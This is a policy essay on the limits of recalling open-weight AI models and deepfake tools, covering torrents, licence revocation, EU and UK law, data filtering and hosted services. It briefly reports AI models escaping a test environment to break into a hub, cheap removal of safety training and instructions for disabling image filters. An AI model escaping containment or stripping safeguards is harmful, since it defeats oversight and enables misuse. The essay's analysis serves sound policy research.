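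Some enthusiasts now make torrents of open models before anyone has tried to remove them. This doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available, since at least one complete copy has to remain online. In late 2026, most of the popular models on one torrent service had fewer than ten computers sharing them. The service also relied on Hugging Face to supply the files while they were still there. If Hugging Face deleted a model, downloads might become slow, and the torrent of a less popular model could stop working. Keeping a large model available may mean storing hundreds of gigabytes on a computer that is always connected.

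A private copy can also sit unused on a disk for years, where no search will find it. Companies keep copies on their servers so that their products don't fail when a download page disappears. These companies would be easier to reach in a recall than anonymous users, because they have addresses, lawyers and customers.

### The case for models that nobody can recall

Amodei argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pairs his argument with a reply from the chipmaker Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, according to Stokel-Walker. Nvidia acknowledges that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but says these risks are not unique to open systems. That is true, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about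 revoking or updating weights. After the Amazon report, Anthropic could change the safeguards for every user of Fable 5, which no publisher of open weights could do.

A stronger defence is that users sometimes need a model that nobody can take away. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment in July 2026. The investigators had to analyse real attack commands, but the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the work, so they ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. They examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours without sending sensitive data to another company. Customers relying on Fable 5 a month earlier had lost it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

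Uren nevertheless expects governments to restrict such models as they become more dangerous. US officials had threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on its own open models. These steps might prevent future releases but would not remove GLM 5.2 from Hugging Face.

### Orders to the provider

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the withdrawal or recall of a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU, but only if an evaluation has first raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal and recall.

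Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Although the Act calls it a request, a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

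The Commission could use this power effectively against a hosted model. For open weights, the provider could delete its own pages, warn users and ask hubs to remove copies, but Article 93 gives neither the provider nor the Commission power over the people who hold copies. The US directive would have had the same limit if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. Anthropic could have stopped supplying the weights to foreign nationals, but those who already had them could have kept using them.

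### Revoking a licence

A developer could also try to end users' permission to use the model, but many popular licences leave little room for this. The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, contains no procedure for withdrawing permission, and the Apache 2.0 licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. A developer can publish later versions on stricter terms, but people who already have the old version can keep using it under its original terms.

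Some developers write their own licences. Meta's licences for later Llama models let it terminate the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. This comes closer to a recall, but a user who follows the terms can keep the model even if Meta later discovers that it is dangerous.

A developer could avoid that problem by reserving the right to revoke the licence for safety reasons. Companies with legal departments might then delete the model, or at least stop offering it to customers. But they might also refuse to build products on a model they could lose at any time. Revocation would affect anonymous users much less, because the file would still work even though using it was unlawful. Someone who got the weights from a torrent may never have accepted the licence, so the developer would have to rely on copyright, which would raise the same doubts as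 in the LLaMA case.

### Making possession a crime

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) creates an offence for England and Wales covering one kind of model, child sexual abuse image-generators. It applies to possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying one, so it covers private copies that an order to a developer could not reach.

The offence's start date is less clear. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the law firm Kingsley Napley's guide *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the Act's expected start date. But at the end of July the official legislation website still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. Parts of an Act often take effect on different dates, so the website is better evidence for this section than the guide's date for the whole Act.

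A ban on possession could also apply to hubs and researchers who need to examine these models. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* lists defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. Ministers can also permit other organisations to possess the generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the generators can do.

Police still have to find the file, usually by searching a suspect's devices, and the law does not delete copies in other countries. The law can deter people from keeping the file, and it gives hubs a clear reason to remove uploads. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Act also bans "nudification" apps, but that ban applies to a type of product and may not cover every model file that could power one.

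Because the offence depends on the tool's purpose, it would clearly cover an adapter trained to produce child abuse images, but probably not a general model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. A person could therefore commit a crime by keeping the adapter but lawfully keep the base model it needs.

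## Differences between images and weights that affect containment

### A simple model of containment

How far a takedown reduces the use of a file depends on where people get it, how many copies the hosts there recognise, and what people do when a copy disappears. Multiplying three shares gives a rough estimate:

R = h × d × k

Here R is the reduction in total views or downloads, h is the share of activity on cooperating hosts, d is the share of that activity the hosts detect and block, and k is the share of blocked activity that stops instead of moving elsewhere.

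In a hypothetical case, people download a model 1,000 times a week. Cooperating hubs supply 800 of those downloads and start blocking 90% of them, or 720. Half of the blocked users give up and the rest find another copy. Total downloads therefore fall by 360, or 36%, although the hubs could truthfully report a success rate of 90%.

| Invented case | Cooperating hosts | Detected there | Not displaced | Reduction |
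|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| Perfect detection | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Every host cooperates | 100% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Nobody moves elsewhere | 80% | 90% | 100% | 72% |
| Uploaders alter most files | 80% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Most users know another source | 80% | 90% | 10% | 7% |

The reduction cannot exceed the smallest of the three shares. In the starting example, a perfect fingerprint would add only four percentage points to the reduction, because half of the blocked users find the model elsewhere.

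The three shares also affect each other, because blocked users have fewer places to go when more hubs cooperate. Raising the first share from 80% to 95% would alone increase the reduction to 43%. If it also raised the undisplaced share to 70%, the reduction would be 60%. Publicity from a takedown can also attract new users, which could make k negative. Posting of AI-made NCII rose on three other forums after MrDeepfakes closed, though probably not only because of the closure.

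### Harm per view and harm per copy

For an intimate image, a 36% reduction is worth having. Each viewing can harm the person shown, so fewer viewings should mean less harm, even if the picture never disappears. The harm is probably not proportional to the number of viewings, since one by an employer may do more damage than a thousand by strangers. Some harm doesn't depend on views at all, as with the victims Ding and colleagues describe who withdraw from online life because they fear harassment.

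A model does harm through what people make with it, and someone with the skill to misuse it needs only one working copy to produce unlimited outputs. Suppose ten such people want a withdrawn model, and each has an independent chance of still getting it. If that chance is 64%, as in the starting example, at least one person is virtually certain to succeed. If it is 10%, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 65%. That probability falls to about 10% only when each person's chance is 1%. These figures understate the risk, because skilled people search harder than average users and may share what they find.

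One copy of a model's weights can also serve many other people. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. They point out that ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves if a professional team publishes a version without them.

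Someone could also run the altered model on a server and sell access. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how people use open language models, notes that a large deployment may count as a single download. In January 2026, a month after its release, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi accounted for 27.2% of the text that leading open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Its downloads did not surge comparably. A fall in downloads is therefore weak evidence that fewer people are using a model.

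Partly reducing access to a harmful model helps much less when the danger comes from a few capable people than when it comes from many casual users. Many of the people who make deepfakes are casual users, and if half of them gave up, there would be fewer pictures and fewer victims. A partial reduction in access to deepfake tools is therefore useful for much the same reason as it is for images.

### Large files and scarce hardware

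An intimate photograph takes up a few megabytes and opens on any phone. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, would take up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. That is far too large for an ordinary home computer to run. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from altering the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to estimates cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If both governments wanted to stop companies from running a particular model, they could reach most of that capacity. But running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, and a single well-equipped server is much easier to hide than a cluster.

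Size also gives no protection against the models most people use. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads, although automated software tests inflate the count for small models. Similarly, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion weights make up 44% of the open models of known size mentioned in research papers. Models of that size run on home computers, where no cloud company can see what people do with them.

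Removing files from hubs works best against people with little skill or patience. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for motivated ones who can find a copy elsewhere. Misusing a text model, once found, may take little skill. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200 of computing.

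Large collections depend on the few people willing to store them. On Hugging Face, for example, 424 accounts held the image-model archive's files. Hubs therefore have few accounts to target, but only while the files stay on hubs.

### How models age

Competition from newer models can make an AI model obsolete, but an intimate photograph doesn't become obsolete, because its harm comes from whom it shows. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through about 108,000 papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model to produce results from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose to a peak and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half.

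Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. That lifespan was 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last less than half as long (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). Whether a model's weights were open made little difference.

Use through hosted services can collapse even faster. Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none was among the month's ten most-used open models, the only ones the data cover. But downloads of Meta's Llama models grew from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, and 11% of new fine-tunes in February 2026 still used Llama. Some of those downloads came from automated systems, but customers of a hosted service evidently abandoned Llama much faster than people who build on their own copies.

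Demand for a model falls as it ages, but the model keeps all its abilities. Scientists have reasons to switch to newer models that may not apply to a criminal, who can use an old model if it can do the harmful task. Some lawful users also need old models, because repeating an experiment exactly requires the original. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* reports that 34.3% of papers using major companies' closed models relied on at least one that had since been shut down. Researchers who use open weights can avoid that problem by archiving them.

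Because demand falls over time, a withdrawal can come too late to prevent many downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply after launch and then levelled off, although other models followed different paths. Lambert and Brand's figures for popular models with 1 to 5 billion weights suggest a slower start. The tenth most downloaded had 24,000 downloads a week after release, 500,000 after a month and 1.5 million after two months. A withdrawal after one week would have come before more than 98% of those downloads. This growth isn't typical, because these models went on to become popular, but it shows that a quick withdrawal can greatly reduce the number of people with copies. It would not affect a skilled user who downloaded the model on the first day.

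### Lawful uses, derivatives and the interests behind them

No legitimate business needs a stranger's intimate photographs, but many depend on open models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found that just over half of the recent studies it examined used at least one open model. Companies use open models to keep sensitive data on their own computers, and communities can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect.

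In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Its signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon and Google, which would have to carry out much of any withdrawal. They might still cooperate over a clearly dangerous model, but unlike a social network asked to remove a victim's photograph, they have a commercial reason to demand strong evidence first.

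Derivatives make withdrawing a model more disruptive. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and adapters that Lambert and Brand tracked were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. If a dangerous ability turned up in a popular Qwen base model, withdrawing it could disrupt thousands of products. Toh and Jain add that each time somebody alters a model and uploads it again, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for it.

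Governments also have interests in open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications, in which customers came to depend on the products and services around the equipment. A government that sees a model as a source of influence may not help a rival recall it.

China's position is less settled than that comparison suggests. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. China might therefore agree to act against a model that also threatened it, even if it rejected restrictions on open models generally.

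### Whether withdrawing one model matters

If a hub deletes one of four equally capable models, users can switch to the other three. Policymakers discuss this problem as marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Likewise, withdrawing a model prevents only the harm that people would not have done with a substitute.

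Even models near the frontier have substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Judging by that test alone, withdrawing gpt-oss-120b a month later would have achieved little, but a test score doesn't show which model would be most useful to a real attacker.

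The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a "boiling frog" objection to judging each model only against those already available. If every release raises the risk by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but after ten the risk is 63% higher. The report therefore recommends first setting a tolerable level of risk and then comparing each addition with that level.

If four developers have released equivalent models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even though withdrawing all four might change a great deal. A regulator that examined the models one at a time would therefore never withdraw any of them. Withdrawing all four might require the cooperation of companies in several countries.

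A closed model with working safeguards is also a poor substitute for an open model with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a skilled team could make it do after further training, and a closed one by what its provider actually allows. They accept that comparing a release with existing tools is useful, but say most evaluations still don't do it systematically.

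Withdrawing a model achieves less when substitutes are available, but it also disrupts lawful users less. They can switch to another model that does the same work, though they may have to rebuild and retest their products. A developer could make switching easier by releasing a safer replacement when it withdraws the original.

The argument about substitutes is weakest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that leading open models were less than a year behind leading closed ones. Withdrawing the first such model might therefore gain only months before another developer released an equivalent. Those months could still matter if defenders used them to repair software or improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

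### The case for restriction and the case that it backfires

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes banning open models as a category but wants to ban any model that fails a safety assessment. To the objection that only criminals would then have the banned models, he replies that many countries have restricted guns despite the same objection. He argues that a US ban could reach model hubs and cloud companies, and that pushing a dangerous model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary firms and users.

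In the formula, such a ban would increase the share of activity on cooperating hosts and persuade more users to give up. That is plausible for companies and casual users. But bad actors could download the weights by torrent and run them on their own computer, at least if the model is small, so MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that they would have to use a platform like Hugging Face or a large cloud service. He recognises that US law cannot easily reach foreign companies, and proposes cooperating with China and making safety a condition of access to the US market.

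Gomes predicts that restrictions would move people from services that authorities can partly monitor to informal channels and foreign providers. Poorer countries would lose the most, because many lack the hardware to train their own models and would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a US case in which at least $160 million worth of AI chips were smuggled, which shows that buyers can evade export controls but not how many purchases the controls prevented. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows widespread disobedience, but use might have been even higher without the bans. Gomes does not claim that every restriction fails, and expects fewer users to move to unmonitored channels if they have affordable access to a supervised alternative.

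Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would weaken innovation and invite retaliation. These objections apply more strongly to a trade measure covering all of a country's models than to withdrawing one model because of a documented danger.

The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Microsoft's letter argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei agrees that open models can expand access and competition, but denies that they necessarily favour defenders. In his statement for Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing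 and distributing a defence takes years.

Both may be right about different dangers. A defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a software flaw and repair it, but having the same model doesn't give a hospital a vaccine. Withdrawing a model that is dangerous mainly for its biological knowledge would therefore harm defenders less than withdrawing one that is good at finding software flaws.

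### Three cases

The table applies these points to three kinds of model. The percentages are invented, chosen to show how the differences could affect the result.

| | Deepfake adapter of a private person | Popular uncensored text model | Frontier model with dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | People who make or share images of her | Many casual users and some skilled ones | A few capable people or groups |
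| Lawful uses | Practically none without her consent | Security research and other uncensored work | Many, including defence |
| Closest substitute | An app that needs one photograph | Thousands of similar models | Perhaps none at first |
| Activity on cooperating hosts | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Detected there | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Not displaced | 80% | 5% | 90% |
| Reduction | 65% | 4% | 77% |

A deepfake adapter of a private person is the kind of model most like an intimate image. Few strangers would look for a model of her if they had not come across it on a hub, so most would probably not look for it elsewhere after the hub deleted it. The hub also loses nothing of value by deleting it. The main weakness of deletion is that it would protect her less from someone who knows her and wants to harm her, such as a former partner, who could use a "nudifier" app instead. Ding and colleagues describe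 a multimillion-dollar business in these apps. DeepNude, an early example from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users.

Withdrawing one popular uncensored model would achieve almost nothing, even if every large hub cooperated, because its users could download another the same day. Hubs might reduce casual use by removing all uncensored models, but they would have to reject thousands that have some lawful uses. Concentrating on versions that uploaders advertise for crime would make more sense, since deleting those would take little away from lawful users.

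The frontier model has the largest reduction in the table but possibly the worst outcome. Its size makes it hard to run outside large companies, and most lawful users would obey a recall. But if ten capable groups wanted it for an attack and each still had a 23% chance of getting it, there would be a 93% chance that at least one got it. A group with the model might still need materials, money and laboratory skill to carry out an attack. An early withdrawal could still reduce the number of groups with a copy and give defenders time to prepare, but nobody could safely assume it had removed the threat.

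## Restrictions before release and on hosted use

A developer doesn't need to find every copy of a dangerous model if it never releases the weights, or if it removes the dangerous ability before release. After a release, governments and payment companies can still act against businesses that run the model for other people, because a business is far easier to find than a file on a home computer.

### Staged and gated release

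In a staged release, a developer gives access to more and more people and watches for problems at each step. In a gated release, the developer chooses who gets access, for example by checking each applicant's identity and purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open models. The table shows five possible stages.

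| Stage | Who has the weights | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Hosted access for chosen partners | The developer | Any partner's access |
| Hosted access for the public | The developer | Everyone's access |
| Download for approved applicants | The developer and the applicants | Future downloads only |
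| Download for anyone | An unknown number of people | Future downloads from its own page only |

The developer loses control at the fourth stage, when people outside the company first receive the weights. Even before that, the developer can't take back what users have made with the model, such as attack software or fake nudes.

Gated download is much closer to open release than to hosting. Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week. The formula for private copies applies here too. If each approved applicant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 applicants and 63% with 1,000. Gating deters people who won't give their names and lets the developer keep a list of whom to ask if it later wants copies deleted, but it doesn't stop anyone who can find a leaked copy.

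A staged release is only useful if the developer learns something at each stage and is willing to stop. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Twelve days of public use might expose faults that ordinary users run into, but it would reveal much less about what an attacker could do with the weights, because users of a hosted model can't freely retrain it.

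The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors get full access to a model before release, try to make it dangerous through further training, and then test it. Its researchers rank these audits, together with control of the training data, among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues say developers should set their warning levels lower for an open release, because they can't correct a mistake afterwards.

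### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, its copies won't know it either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of questions about biology that is relevant to such weapons but harmless in itself.

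The filter worked in two steps:

1. Software searched every training document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents passed at this point.
2. A small AI classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%.

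Filtering didn't lower the models' scores on tests of unrelated knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training to scramble a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

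| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on Wikipedia text | Held | Quickly stopped working |
| Further training on biothreat-related text | Held for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, supplied with the question | Failed | Held |
| Further training and a supplied passage together | Failed | Failed |

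Safeguards added after training tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little retraining can bring it back. A model whose training data was filtered has to learn the material for the first time. In these tests, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added later.

Even so, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. Making the question set and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder still to assemble. Filtering is therefore likely to stop someone who has a computer but no specialist texts, and less likely to stop a well-funded group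 with its own experts, though such a group also needs a model's help less.

### What filtering did not prevent

The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could read the passage without the model. That is a good reply when one page contains everything, but a capable model might still help by combining many pages and explaining them to a beginner.

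The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

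Their experiments covered only text, so they don't show whether filtering would prevent deepfakes. An image model that had never seen a naked body would presumably make poor fake nudes at first. But nude pictures are easy to collect, unlike expert material on weapons, so finding training material would be much less of an obstacle to retraining the model. A user could also add the missing ability with an adapter.

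The results also may not carry over fully to larger models. Casper and colleagues point to research in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a model could infer a dangerous ability from harmless documents that passed the filter. A developer might discover that filtering had failed only at the end of an expensive training run, and have to start again.

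### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar approach to a different danger, cyberattacks, with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
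|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so other improvements far outweighed the cuts. An attacker who noticed the difference could also switch to DeepSeek's model.

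One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot removed the material late. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may already have learned a good deal about attacks, and further training might restore that ability. Another reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Finding and repairing a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, and Casper and colleagues treat separating attack from defence as an open question for data filtering.

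Reducing the ability was still a more promising approach than relying on the model to refuse. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, and that its limited skill was a bigger obstacle. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The cuts to K3.1 Pro may make some unskilled users' attacks fail, but a skilled user can correct the model's mistakes or try another model.

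### Harmful models on hosted services

Many people use open models by paying a company to run them and sending requests through an application programming interface (API). *MONET* searched two such companies for the image models it had classified as made for harmful services and found 3,930 API entries, all but two at one company.

This figure, like the study's figures for hubs, is not a count of deepfake models, because 2,738 of the entries were for sexualised poses or camera angles. The companies don't disclose how often customers use the models, but 202 of them had more than 10,000 downloads each on their original hubs.

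The company running a model can cut off all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can also keep the model available but block certain requests, check generated images, or ask customers to identify themselves. Safeguards packaged with open weights are much weaker because users can delete them. Of the 1,141 full image models in *MONET*, only 45 came with a widely used safety filter, and eight of those models' descriptions explained how to turn it off.

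Restrictions on hosted use depend on the host choosing to apply them. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools running on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in a photograph when simply asked, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

Removing a model from a hub doesn't automatically remove it from these services. About 39% of the API entries matched models in the archive site's catalogue, some of which may no longer be on their original hubs. *MONET* recommends that API companies screen models before offering them and record where they came from. A shared hash list could work better for these companies than for hubs, because a company that wants to comply has no reason to disguise files from its own checks.

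Restricting hosted services stops people who lack a suitable computer or the patience to install a model. It doesn't stop those who already run models at home, and a determined seller can rent a server and start a new service. Such a seller still has to find customers and collect their money, so payment companies could apply pressure as they did to Civitai. *MONET* traced 668 models to one operation that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions.

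### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That description is accurate for apps made to undress people, but the rules for general image tools are more complicated.

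Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new text. It bans systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

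The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

The second situation matters most for open models. A hosted service can meet the requirement with filters that its users can't remove. If a developer publishes an image tool's weights, users can remove the filter, and it is uncertain whether removing it counts as a significant modification. If it does, a removable filter may be enough to comply; otherwise, developers may have to filter their training data or withhold the weights.

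It is harder to tell whether the ban applies to adapters and bare weight files, because it covers AI systems and not the models inside them. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. Someone who modifies a model and offers a finished undressing tool can therefore fall under the ban, but Alexandersson considers it unclear whether someone who shares only the weights does.

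It is also unclear whether the ban covers private users. Alexandersson includes them, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, says it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the text Jarovsky quotes restricts use by a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home might therefore fall outside the ban, though he could still be breaking national criminal law. The Commission may settle some of these questions in its guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

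According to Stanciuc, on the day the ban took effect the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it. These companies can act even when an app's operator is anonymous or outside the EU. An app that disappears from both stores loses customers who would have found it by browsing, and it loses more if it also disappears from search results. People who already have the app or know a website's address can still use it.

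### Measuring whether a ban reduces use

The EU ban is only days old, so its effect on use can't yet be known. Two earlier cases give reasons for caution. Posting on three other forums rose after MrDeepfakes closed, and Grok was still making sexualised images of real people after X restricted the feature in January 2026. But many customers of nudification apps are probably less determined than the people who post on those forums, so more of them may give up when an app becomes hard to find.

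Researchers could test whether the EU ban reduces use by comparing visits and payments from EU countries with those from similar countries without a ban, before and after 2 December 2026. Counting the apps that stores remove would not show this, since one operator can publish the same service under several names. Britain would be a poor comparison country because it has passed its own ban. Researchers would also have to allow for people who use a virtual private network to appear to be outside the EU. A fall in visits to known apps could mean that users had moved to substitutes, including tools on model hubs, so the study would need to track those too.

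Lawsuits should be tested the same way. A court order against one operator may close a popular service without reducing the number of fake nudes if its customers quickly switch to another service.

### Costs to research, small developers and lawful users

Keeping weights closed limits what outside researchers can do. Tse and colleagues point out that some research into how models work requires the weights, and that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims more thoroughly when they have them. A developer could give approved researchers access, but it would then be choosing its own critics, and people at well-known universities would probably find it easier to get approval. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but each additional holder of the weights would still increase the risk of a leak.

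Small developers use open models to avoid the cost of training their own. If they can only rent access, they depend on the host's prices and on its decision to keep offering the model, and they can't keep sensitive data on their own computers.

Proposals for stricter release rules can avoid much of this burden by applying only to the most capable models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models near the frontier in dangerous fields for this reason. The small models that most people download would mostly remain unrestricted. This compromise will become harder to maintain if small models gain the abilities that only large ones have now.

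Filtering training data adds little to a large developer's costs. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, although the complete filtering run occupied 80 powerful processors for about a day and a half. Filtering may be a bigger problem for lawful users whose work resembles the banned subject. The paper's strict filter deleted documents because of the words in them, so it also removed harmless biology texts.

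A virologist could partly make up for this by giving the filtered model the papers she is working from. She would then benefit from the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found. They suggest that the provider of a hosted service could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. This remedy would be harder to apply to hacking, because a defender often has to analyse an unfamiliar attack quickly and may not have the right documents to hand.

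The nudification ban restricts lawful users much less. It allows images made with the explicit consent of the person shown, and edits to an intimate picture that don't expose more of the body, such as correcting its colours. But consent is hard to prove in practice. An adult performer may want to make AI images of herself, but a service can't tell from her photograph that she is the person uploading it. The service can ask for identification, which she may not want to give to such a company, or refuse everyone, including her.
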